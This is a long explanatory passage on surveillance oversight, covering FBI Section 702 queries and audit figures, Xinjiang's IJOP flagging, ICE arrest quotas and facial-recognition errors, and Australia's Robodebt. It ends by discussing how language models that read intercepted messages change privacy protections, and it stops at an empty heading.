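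The analysts had no specific facts suggesting that their searches would find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, which the rules then also allowed them to search for. They searched for the protesters and the donors using a "batch job", a tool that runs a long list of search terms under a single justification, so one mistaken justification could cover the whole list. An analyst who looked up donors one by one might have stopped to ask what they had to do with a foreign power.

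Many other improper searches were accidents. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. The FBI chose that setting so that staff would not miss a threat, but some staff searched intercepted messages without knowing it.

In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley describing 12 proven cases since 2003 of staff intentionally misusing the agency's interception systems. Several had spied on partners or former partners. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend. A woman who suspected her husband of an affair monitored a foreign phone number she had found in his mobile. Another man listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years.

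These three cases happened before Section 702 existed, but they show how such searches come to light. Auditors found the first man's queries four days later. The woman reported herself. The other man's colleagues learned of his eavesdropping because one of the women he listened to suspected it and told another government employee. The count of twelve is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who kept quiet and escaped the audits.

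The FBI's disciplinary rules now list searching for information about a romantic interest as an example of intentional misconduct. Anyone suspected of such misconduct immediately loses access to the data while the FBI investigates. In its first report to Congress under these rules, which covered June 2023 to November 2024, the FBI said it had found no queries unrelated to its investigations.

### Why the FBI searched for fewer Americans

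The number of Americans the FBI searches for has fallen steeply. The yearly figures run from December to November:

| Year | American search terms used by the FBI | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for careless queries (June); written reason before every search, a lawyer's approval for every batch job, and no more Section 702 data in a tool that searched many databases at once (September) |
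| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer's approval for every query about an American, Justice Department audits of all of them, and a near-ban on searches purely for evidence of a crime (April) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI begins to count the use of a filter as a query |

The number of American search terms that FBI staff used fell by 90 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Most of the fall must have come before April 2024, when a new law began to require approval and an audit for every query about an American. The law took effect almost five months into the 2024 count. At the average rate of 2023, FBI staff would have used about 22,000 American search terms by then, but they used only 5,518 in the whole year.

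The 2023 changes are more likely causes, but they came too close together to tell their effects apart using yearly totals. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed the causes systematically. The department suggests that staff may be put off by the long form and the wait for a lawyer, tired of audits, or afraid of punishment for a simple mistake.

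There is stronger evidence that requiring a lawyer's approval made batch jobs safer. From 2019 to 2021, auditors found tens of thousands of improper queries in these jobs. They have found only a few since September 2023, when a lawyer first had to approve every batch. A lawyer who reads one justification can stop a mistake that would otherwise affect thousands of people. The improvement lasted even as the number of queries in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, so it does not simply reflect less use of the tool.

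In 2021, FBI searches began to leave out Section 702 data by default, but the query counts do not show how much difference this made. The FBI ran 3,171,012 queries about Americans in the first half of that year and 223,041 in the second, a fall of 93 per cent. Almost all of the queries in the first half came from a few batch jobs by one user, who was looking for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat to American infrastructure. These jobs also show that the FBI may run queries about Americans it does not suspect.

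Closer review was possible when there were fewer queries. At 20 minutes per query, lawyers could check 7,413 queries in about 2,500 hours, a year's work for one or two people. At the same rate, checking 3 million queries would take about a million hours.

The fall in searches may also have a drawback. Witnesses from the FBI and the Justice Department told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that staff might be skipping searches they ought to run and could miss a threat. Some privacy scholars value this friction, but it can discourage necessary searches as well as needless ones, and the yearly totals do not show which kind declined.

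### What the yearly totals leave out

The way the government counts queries can exaggerate a fall in their number. Since 2022, the main FBI figure has included each search term only once a year, however often staff use it. An analyst who searches for the same email address every Monday adds one to the year's total. This probably explains why The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability to Use Notorious* (2026) gives more than 200,000 searches for 2022, while the oversight board's staff give 119,383 search terms. Comparing the first number with the 57,094 terms counted in 2023 would greatly exaggerate the fall.

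This rule does not explain the fall from 57,094 to 5,518, because the government counted both years in the same way. But the totals are accurate only if analysts label their searches correctly. In 2021, auditors found more than 60,000 queries with the wrong label, and in over 90 per cent of these the analyst had failed to mark an American as American. By 2022 and 2023, most labelling errors marked non-Americans as American, which would have inflated the count. Some of the later fall could therefore reflect better labelling, though nobody has published an estimate.

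Staff can also read messages without running a query. The Justice Department has heard anecdotes of FBI staff going through Section 702 data by hand, perhaps to avoid the form and the lawyer. An analyst who scrolls through all of the engineer's emails until she reaches his cousin's invades more people's privacy than a targeted search would, but her reading isn't included in the count of queries.

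The rise of about a third in 2025 may also partly reflect how searches are counted. That year the FBI began counting each use of the filter as a query. It also ran 1,081 searches for Americans to meet its duty to disclose evidence in court cases, up from 113. If the yearly total includes these searches, they could account for about half of the rise. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls the overall increase slight and says the number stays low partly because staff are cautious about the new rules.

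The FBI's figures also leave out searches by the other three agencies. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 search terms associated with Americans in 2025, up from 4,684 in 2022 and slightly more than the FBI used in 2025. Officials attribute most of the increase to the NSA's work on terrorism and cyberattacks. The total excludes NSA searches that retrieved only data about messages, such as who contacted whom.

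### What 99 per cent compliance means

In the first year after the law of April 2024, 98.66 per cent of the FBI's queries about Americans followed all the rules, and 99.3 per cent met the basic legal standard. Most of the violations were administrative slips such as typing errors. At the query volumes of 2024 and 2025, a 98.66 per cent compliance rate would mean roughly 75 to 100 improper queries a year, a great improvement on the earlier period, when a single improper batch covered 19,000 donors.

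The figure comes from the Justice Department's own auditors. The department's inspector general accepted the auditors' legal judgments and did not check individual queries. The auditors review every query that the FBI has labelled as concerning an American, but only a sample of the rest, so they may miss a query about an American that was labelled incorrectly. However, they uncovered many of the earlier abuses and reported them to the court.

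The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has said that the bureau's queries are more than 99 per cent compliant "per the FISA Court itself", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. The court cited a figure of 99.1 per cent in March 2025, but it took that figure from Justice Department reviews of queries in 17 FBI field divisions and did not make an independent count.

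The FBI's internal audit office, which carries out the second check, has long had more than a dozen vacancies. Its head resigned in April 2025 after the FBI decided to abolish the post and move the office into another division. The Justice Department's legal duty to audit every query about an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general refused to conclude from one good year that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

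### The filter that left no record

Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems for storing intercepted messages has had a "participants filter". Suppose an analyst searches for the engineer in Istanbul and gets 500 messages. The filter gives her a menu of everyone who sent him a message or received one from him. If she picks the cousin, the screen shows only the dozen messages that the cousin sent or received.

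If the analyst had typed the cousin's address into the search box, she would have needed a lawyer's approval and a written reason, and the system would have recorded her search. She needed neither to pick the cousin from the menu, and the system did not record her choice.

A Justice Department team noticed the problem in August 2024, while reviewing an FBI field office. In February 2025 the department decided that using the filter counted as a query, and the FBI switched it off. The FBI rebuilt the filter to require approval and keep a record, and switched it back on that year. Nobody can find out how often staff used it in the previous decade.

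The oversight board's staff think the harm was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already found. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, praises this account for demystifying the debate. The staff's argument has some force, since the analyst could have read all 500 messages anyway. But her reason for the first search concerned the engineer. The rules on queries about Americans exist to make sure someone asks whether an analyst has a reason to single out a particular person, and no one had asked that about the engineer's cousin.

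The Justice Department thinks most, but not necessarily all, uses of the filter would have met the legal standard. It found no evidence that FBI staff had used the filter for improper searches on Americans. This is weak reassurance because the department lacked the best evidence, a record of how staff used the filter.

The government has kept secret the surveillance court's 17 March 2026 ruling on filters, so the public knows about it only from the press and from senators who have read it. According to a Wired report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. The New York Times reported that the judge regarded narrowing the results to one American's messages as a search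 of that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools.

The Times, citing a person familiar with the ruling, reported that the order affected the NSA and the CIA as well as the FBI, and that the Justice Department was appealing. It is not clear whether the judge objected to the FBI's rebuilt filter, similar tools at the other agencies, or both. Press accounts also do not give the number of Americans whose messages analysts reached in this way. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of Section 702, says the court found "major compliance problems". The court nevertheless allowed collection to continue for another year.

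Eight days after the ruling, the government reported in a fact sheet that the FBI's compliance rate was 98.9 per cent. Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued that month mentioned the court's findings. The compliance figure may still have been accurate for the queries that auditors checked.

Auditors can report compliance correctly for the queries an agency logs and still miss violations in searches it doesn't log. Suppose an agency logs 7,000 queries about Americans in a year, and 70 of them break the rules. Its auditors will report 99 per cent compliance. Suppose its analysts also used a filter 7,000 times to single out Americans, each time without approval or a written reason, and the log omitted these searches. Then 7,070 of 14,000 searches broke the rules, and real compliance was just under 50 per cent. More auditors would not change the reported figure if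 they all worked from the same log.

The law gave the government until 13 September to release the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. It had done neither by late October, when Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation.

### Section 702 in December 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the agencies are still collecting messages and searching them. The law allows collection to continue until the court's yearly approval expires on 17 March 2027. WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that companies must keep handing over data or risk a fine of $250,000 a day. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wants Congress to act soon, in case companies stop complying.

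Congress has not agreed to renew Section 702. In April the House passed a bill to extend it until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill. Some supporters now want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Reform groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on a warrant requirement. The matter was still open on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary from 4 December.

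The House bill would make it a crime to knowingly break the search rules. Staff of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would also have to check all of the FBI's searches about Americans every month, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Those reviewers would be outside the Justice Department, but they could check only the searches the FBI's systems had recorded.

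## Reviewers under pressure to confirm

FBI lawyers can stop an analyst who wants to search without a good reason. Elsewhere, a reviewer may doubt a flag that her superiors want her to confirm. If she will suffer for rejecting it, her ability to spot errors may not protect anyone.

### How Xinjiang's platform flags people

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The researchers could read the app's forms and source code but could not log in or see the central system.

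The platform draws on cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and officials who question people at home. It flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal, or leave their registered area without permission. The app also lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who seldom use their front door. Much of this seems to run on simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate the driver.

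In Xinjiang, each flag reaches an official as an "investigative mission". The official questions the person or his relatives, sometimes searches his phone, and records on a form whether he seems suspicious and whether the police should look further. This human review is better than most in one respect, because the official can ask the person for an explanation, such as why his electricity bill went up. The railway police's reviewer sees only a photograph and four text messages.

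### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the results of these investigations in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" there that week.

| What officials reported | People | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
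| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" is the government's name for camps that held up to a million people, according to estimates Human Rights Watch considers credible. Officials sent 22 people to these camps for every person they detained on criminal grounds. They had little time to investigate, since the bulletin is dated the last day it covers.

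The bulletin has no category for people whom officials cleared. Even if officials cleared everyone missing from its categories, they rejected fewer than 2 per cent of the flags. The totals for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, so one digit is probably wrong, but using that total would raise the share only to 2.5 per cent. German staff who check flags on air passengers reject 59 per cent.

Officials in Xinjiang did find errors. They reported that some flagged people had moved away, some phones were in other people's names, and some people were dead while someone else used their documents. A careful reviewer ought to report such things, because they may mean that the platform has flagged the wrong person. The regional command treated them as further grounds for suspicion. It called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track them down, even when the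 person did not seem to exist.

The bulletin does allow public employees to settle the matter with their employer and write a guarantee if the check finds no problem.

*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) required officials who could not yet rule out a suspicion of terrorism to put the person in "concentrated training" and continue the investigation there. They had three days to report. *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 2* gave the same instruction for people who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies abroad and then entered the country.

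A rule like this can matter more than the skill of the officials. Suppose they investigate 1,000 people, ten of whom are dangerous. They clear 600 of the innocent, prove the case against five of the dangerous, and remain unsure about the other 395. If they release people when in doubt, they detain only the five proven dangerous. If they detain people when in doubt, the same investigations lead them to detain 400, of whom 390 are innocent.

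### When only one kind of mistake is punished

The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. Human Rights Watch says failure can be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detain officials suspected of disloyalty as part of the same security campaign. Officials seem to risk little by wrongly detaining someone, because detainees have no right to a lawyer and China has no independent courts or free press to take up their cases.

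Some simple arithmetic shows how this affects a reviewer who cares only about her own safety. Let M be the penalty for rejecting a correct flag, F the penalty for confirming a wrong one, and p the chance that a flag is correct. On average, rejecting the flag costs her M × p and confirming it costs her F × (1 − p). She is safer confirming it whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If the two penalties are equal, she should confirm a flag when it is more likely than not to be correct. If the penalty for missing a suspect is 99 times the penalty for a false detention, she should confirm any flag with more than a 1 per cent chance of being correct. If nobody punishes false detentions, F is zero and she should confirm every flag that has any chance of being correct.

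Better training would hardly help in that last case. A skilled reviewer might know that one flag has a 60 per cent chance of being correct and another only 0.1 per cent, but she would still be safer confirming both. This reasoning leaves out conscience and laziness, the second of which could lead her to reject a flag if confirming it meant more work.

Chinese authorities say the systems target terrorists "with precision". Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) concludes from a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees that the platform selects people arbitrarily for possible detention. Rejection rates can't settle this dispute, because reviewers who are afraid to reject flags would confirm nearly all of them whether or not the platform was precise.

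### Arrest targets in the United States

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have also had arrest targets, though they do not risk being sent to a camp for letting someone go, and judges can order them to explain an arrest. In January 2025, Trump administration officials told each field office to make 75 arrests a day and said managers would be "held accountable" for falling short, according to press reports collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE directed to increase arrests to meet daily quotas* (2025). Within weeks, two senior officials reportedly lost their posts over the slow pace of arrests.

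*ICE's Expansion Under Trump*, by the watchdog group American Oversight, says that in May 2025 senior officials reportedly demanded 3,000 arrests a day nationwide. It adds that the administration moved agents from investigating immigrants with serious criminal backgrounds to arresting people without criminal records, including at immigration appointments. Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* (2025) reports that a government lawyer denied in court that a policy of 3,000 arrests a day existed.

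But ICE officers in Oregon later testified that their superiors had told them to make eight arrests a day (Levin, 2026, *ICE agents reveal daily arrest quotas and surveillance app in rare court testimony*, the Guardian). Both statements can be true, because a local office can have a target without a national policy.

An arrest target gives officers a reason not to reject weak leads. If they have good grounds to arrest three people but must arrest eight, they have to find five more. A wrong arrest counts towards the target just as a correct one does, unless someone later removes it from the count.

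### Two apps and one arrest

ICE officers decide where to look for people using ELITE, an app developed by Palantir, the maker of Maven. The app maps potential deportation targets in a given area. Once officers have stopped someone, they can use a second app, Mobile Fortify, to identify the person. The officer points a phone at the person's face, and the app searches government databases and returns a name, a date of birth and any deportation order.

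*Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, reports that the app's database holds about 200 million photographs and that, according to department documents, even US citizens have no right to refuse a scan. Illinois and Chicago, which are suing the department, allege that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025 and that the department keeps the data for up to 15 years, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

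ICE has told lawmakers that its facial recognition app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and should be trusted over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. American police forces, by contrast, commonly tell their officers to treat a face match as a lead. An ICE officer who accepts the agency's view has no reason to look for other evidence, and a detained citizen whose birth certificate contradicts the app has little other proof to offer. ICE's claim is hard to reconcile with the department's argument that its tools are not high-impact because a person reviews their results, an argument Froude criticises.

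On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn, Oregon, stopped a van carrying farm workers. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the officers had chosen the location partly with ELITE. They smashed a window and pulled out a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A. Mobile Fortify gave two different wrong names for her.

When the agent scanned her face, the app found a "very similar person" called Maria, but the agent testified to being unsure whether this was the same woman. The doubt was justified, yet ICE still took her to a detention centre in another state that day. IBTimes UK reports that agents detained about 35 other people in the same operation. Because officers were already picking people by neighbourhood, it may have made little difference whether the app identified her correctly.

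ICE released M-J-M-A within days, after her lawyers went to court. According to Biometric Update's *Data, quotas and biometric surveillance are reshaping US immigration enforcement*, the false matches did not trigger an audit, and an ICE officer testified that he could not comment on the app's success rate.

The department replies that the app is lawful, uses a high threshold for a match and searches only limited immigration databases. A high threshold should make wrong matches rarer, but outsiders need an error rate to judge how rare. Mobile Fortify can also correct an officer's mistake. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* describes how agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old US citizen who had no identity card with him, and ignored his protests. They let him go after about an hour, once a face scan confirmed that he was telling the truth. Because the agents believed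 the app and had not believed him, his release depended on the app being right.

### A judge makes wrongful arrests more costly

The day after M-J-M-A's arrest, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the agents involved to answer questions at a hearing. In February 2026 he found a pattern of unlawful arrests in Oregon. Until the case ends, agents there may arrest someone without a warrant only if they first determine that this particular person is likely to escape before they can get one. The government must also record the circumstances of each such arrest and report on these arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

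The order raises the penalty F, because an officer who arrests people indiscriminately must now account for it to a judge. But the order applies only in Oregon, it came more than three months after the arrests in Woodburn, and the government appealed in April. It also concerns the risk of escape, so it does not stop an agent from trusting a wrong match.

Officials in Xinjiang were under no comparable order, and a man in a camp there had no lawyer who could request one. M-J-M-A's lawyers filed her petition on the day of her arrest. Courts can act only on the cases that reach them, and most people affected by a bad match will not get legal help so quickly.

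### Reports on student protesters

Reviewers can also come under pressure over the list of names they receive. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, university teachers sued the Trump administration for trying to deport foreign students and academics over their pro-Palestinian views. At the July 2025 trial, Peter Hatch, who helps run the intelligence office of ICE's investigations division, explained how his analysts had written reports on protesters.

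In March 2025, Hatch's superiors directed him to Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. ICE drew analysts from its counterterrorism, counterintelligence and cyber units to go through the names. The flags came from a website rather than software, but the analysts' job was much like that of other reviewers. More than 75 per cent of the people the unit referred for deportation came from this list, according to JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list to target* (2025).

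The analysts wrote about 200 reports, or one for every 25 names. Hatch described the 200 as people who had potentially violated US law, according to First Amendment Watch. But the analysts may have dropped many of the other names simply because they belonged to US citizens, whom ICE cannot deport, so the low ratio does not necessarily mean that the selection was strict.

The report on Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, contained her Canary Mission profile and an opinion article she had co-written for the student newspaper, according to The Tufts Daily's *ICE official confirms use of Canary Mission in Rümeysa Öztürk’s arrest* (2025). A report on the Georgetown scholar Badar Khan Suri described his research and teaching and included other people's claims that he spread "Hamas propaganda", according to The Hoya's *DHS Targeted Khan Suri for Academic Speech, Lawyers Allege*.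 An analyst could verify that Öztürk co-wrote the article and never consider whether that was a reason to deport her.

Hatch's office passed some of the reports to Andre Watson, who led another part of the division and referred people to the State Department, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates*. The analysts evidently did not have to write a report on every name, and their superiors could hold a report back. It is unclear whether an analyst could have refused to work on the list at all, or what would have happened if she had.

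In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the deportation policy violated the constitutional right to free speech. According to Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025), his 161-page opinion describes the analysts' work. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the teachers, writes in *Landmark Trial Ends With Court’s Ruling to Come* that nobody outside the government had seen the reports before the trial. The teachers, their lawyers and the judge provided the protection in this case, months after the arrests.

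### Analysts who refused or told the press

Reviewers sometimes refuse despite the consequences. In September 2014, 43 reservists of Israel's Unit 8200 signed an open letter saying they would no longer take part in the surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. They said the unit gathered private information on people who had nothing to do with violence, and that Israel used it to pressure some of them into becoming informers. The army dismissed the signatories from the reserves.

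The surveillance continued, and in May 2021 the army used its tool for finding people who resembled known militants. The letter may have discouraged some practices inside the unit, but there is no public evidence that it did.

An agency can usually work around a few refusals. If one of the railway force's thirty reviewers refuses, her 40 daily flags go to the other 29, who each get one or two more. If twenty refuse, the remaining ten have 120 flags each, and the force must hire people, shorten the checks or examine fewer travellers. A mass refusal can therefore slow an agency down, as long as it still needs people to review the flags.

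Edward Snowden achieved more by disclosing documents than he could have by resigning. In 2013, while working as an NSA contractor, he gave journalists files showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this, and Congress ended bulk collection under that law. He also exposed surveillance under Section 702, but Congress has repeatedly renewed that section. The United States charged him with espionage offences, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

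The public learned of Mobile Fortify from leaked ICE emails that 404 Media published in the summer of 2025. By January 2026, Illinois and Chicago had sued, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban such apps except at official border crossings. The department defended the app and kept using it.

These cases suggest that refusal alone seldom changes a practice, but that disclosure can when a court or legislature takes it up. They are a poor basis for estimating how often either works, because quiet refusals leave no record. An analyst may mark a doubtful flag as unresolved, or put off a case until everyone has forgotten it. The Xinjiang bulletin of June 2017 criticizes "mediocre handling" and officials' failure to check some people. Some may have been overworked or careless, and others may have been protecting their neighbours.

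Somebody also leaked the Xinjiang bulletins, but China had no independent court to act on them. Human Rights Watch, which had described the app some months earlier, had called on China to shut the platform down and asked foreign governments to sanction the officials responsible.

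## What changes when software does the reading

An analyst's refusal matters only as long as the agency needs her. Agencies have needed many analysts because somebody had to read what they gathered. The shortage of analysts has protected the public, because a state has to choose whom to watch if examining one person takes hours.

US Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito made this argument in 2012, in a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. He wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, so police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

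### What it costs to follow one person

Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They assumed an FBI agent costs $50 an hour and compared the costs of different ways to secretly track a suspect around the clock for 28 days. The last column below shows how many suspects $1 million would cover.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour | Suspects per $1 million |
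|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 | 5 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 | 14 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 | about 4,200 |
| Phone location from the cheapest phone company | $30 | $0.04 | about 33,000 |

The beeper saves fairly little money because two agents still have to follow the suspect. GPS is far cheaper because agents only have to attach and remove the device. Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new method as a search under the Fourth Amendment if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They answer the objection that their rule punishes police for being efficient by saying that greater efficiency is welcome, but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

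Their figures leave out the time it takes to review the location data. Suppose an agent needs ten hours to review a month of one phone's movements. At $50 an hour, the review adds $500 to the $30 cost of tracking the phone, so most of the money goes to the agent's time and $1 million covers only about 1,900 suspects. If software could do the same job for a dollar, the number would go back up to about 32,000.

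### How many people have to go along with it

A state that needs many analysts depends on their willingness to do the work. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 residents, as well as a large network of informers. Any of them could refuse an order, work slowly or tell an outsider about the work.

Suppose each person who works on an illegal programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, whatever the others do. With 2,000 people, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent with 20 people. These staffing levels come from the claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000.

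Real employees share loyalties and fears, so this sum overstates the protection. The Stasi's staff, for example, served it for almost forty years. Each person on a small staff may also have wider access, which would make each leak more damaging. Snowden was only one contractor.

### Australia stops checking each case

Australia's welfare department shows what can happen when a government no longer needs staff to examine each case. The department had long compared the income that benefit claimants declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies that were most likely to involve overpayment.

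In 2016 the department introduced an online system that became known as Robodebt. It sent about 20,000 letters a week, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). The department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times as many as its staff had reviewed by hand. It could do this without a matching increase in officers because people who received a letter had to explain the discrepancy themselves, usually through a website. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* reports that a Senate committee counted at least 200,000 people affected between November 2016 and March 2017.

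Robodebt often spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, when she had no work. The software would assume she had earned $500 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully declared no income. An officer with her payslips could have seen the mistake. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*.

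In 2017, before that ruling, the Ombudsman found that the data matching worked well and that the system did not produce significantly more discrepancies than the manual process, as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports. He presumably meant as a share of cases, since the number of cases had risen so steeply. Even at the same error rate, the higher volume would have multiplied the harm. If one case in five was wrong, the old system would have made 4,000 mistakes a year and the new one about 157,000.

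Robodebt cannot show the effect of human review by itself, because the department made other changes when it stopped checking files by hand. It also made people disprove their debts and no longer pursued only the most suspicious cases. Officers who had to apply the same averaging would have produced the same false debts. But at 20,000 files a year, they would have needed 19 years to reach 381,000 people, and someone might have stopped the scheme long before then.

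### From messages to conclusions

Robodebt compared numbers, but a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work with ordinary text. It can summarise a long correspondence, link it to other records and rank thousands of people by how well they fit a description.

In the invented example, the railway police could use software to read all 400 of a traveller's messages and compare them with his journeys and phone contacts. Instead of the four messages that the earlier software picked out, the reviewer might now see one sentence saying that the man seems to have agreed to deliver a gun on Friday.

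This greatly raises the number of people she and her colleagues can examine, though there is still a limit. If thirty reviewers read 400 messages from each traveller at five seconds a message, they can get through 432 travellers in an eight-hour day. If they instead spend 20 seconds reading only a summary for each traveller, they can get through 43,200, a hundred times as many.

The summary is also harder to check than the messages. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), language models produce false or misleading analysis that sounds persuasive, and AI can mistake humour for a threat. A reviewer may recognise a joke when she sees the original message, but if she sees only the summary, she has to go back to the messages, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. The online workers who checked emissions figures missed most errors of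 this kind, even though they could compare each figure with its source.

A language model can also look for things no list of search terms would capture, such as loss of faith in the government. Previously, a police force would have needed people to read everyone's messages to do that.

### What agencies are known to do

Some intelligence uses of language models are public. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that American national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The Brennan Center reports that Maven includes Claude and that the military uses it to speed up the analysis of targets.

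The heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said in 2024 that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find important information in large amounts of data. Privacy International, which quotes them, infers that agencies can probably also analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. Its inferences are mainly about Britain.

Nobody outside the agencies knows how much of the Section 702 store, if any, a language model has read. ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), an article in favour of a warrant requirement, warns that a model could scan the store continuously for certain sentiments and flag people to law enforcement. It presents this only as a possibility, because the software agencies use to search the store is classified.

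### Whether a machine's reading counts

Under some American rules and arguments, an intrusion starts only when a person looks. Under a Defense Department regulation from 1982, information counted as "collected" only when an intelligence employee had received it for official use. Data that arrived electronically also had to be in intelligible form. An agency could therefore store millions of messages without officially having collected them. The department changed the definition in 2016, and information now counts as collected as soon as an intelligence unit receives it.

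In 2005 Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in The Washington Post that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by sifting data, because it is not sentient. In his view, sifting even protects privacy, since it keeps intelligence officers from reading most messages.

Posner was more cautious about mass surveillance two years later, in a ruling on GPS tracking that Bankston and Soltani quote. He wrote that new technology made "wholesale surveillance" affordable, and that it was too early to rule out that such a programme could raise a constitutional question.

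In 2014, Schneier replied to arguments like Posner's by comparing a computer with a dog. People don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it cannot remember the details or tell anyone. A computer can store what it receives and alert a person, and people under surveillance cannot know whether it will. The European Court of Human Rights also counts interception and storage as intrusions.

Posner's argument fits the software of 2005 better than it fits a language model. A simple filter that looks for names and phone numbers does not have to record anything about the messages it discards. A language model can record that one person is pregnant, another is in debt and a third is thinking of leaving her husband. An officer who later reads these records learns all of this without opening a message.

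But Posner was right that people can benefit when fewer officers read their messages. Some NSA staff have spied on former partners, which a language model has no personal motive to do. In the search of ten million people, the software wrongly flagged 10,000. If a language model correctly cleared 9,000 of them before any reviewer saw their files, their messages would stay private from the police. The model could also record each instruction it received, whereas an analyst who scrolls through messages by hand may leave no record of whom she was looking for.

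The gain depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. If it runs ten such searches for ten different purposes, reviewers will again see 10,000 innocent people, and the software will have gone through everyone's messages ten times. The software may also make it easier for an officer to spy on a former girlfriend, since he can ask for a summary instead of reading her emails. And if the software is wrong about someone, there may be no human reader to notice, as many Australians found when they received a debt letter.

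### What would count as a query

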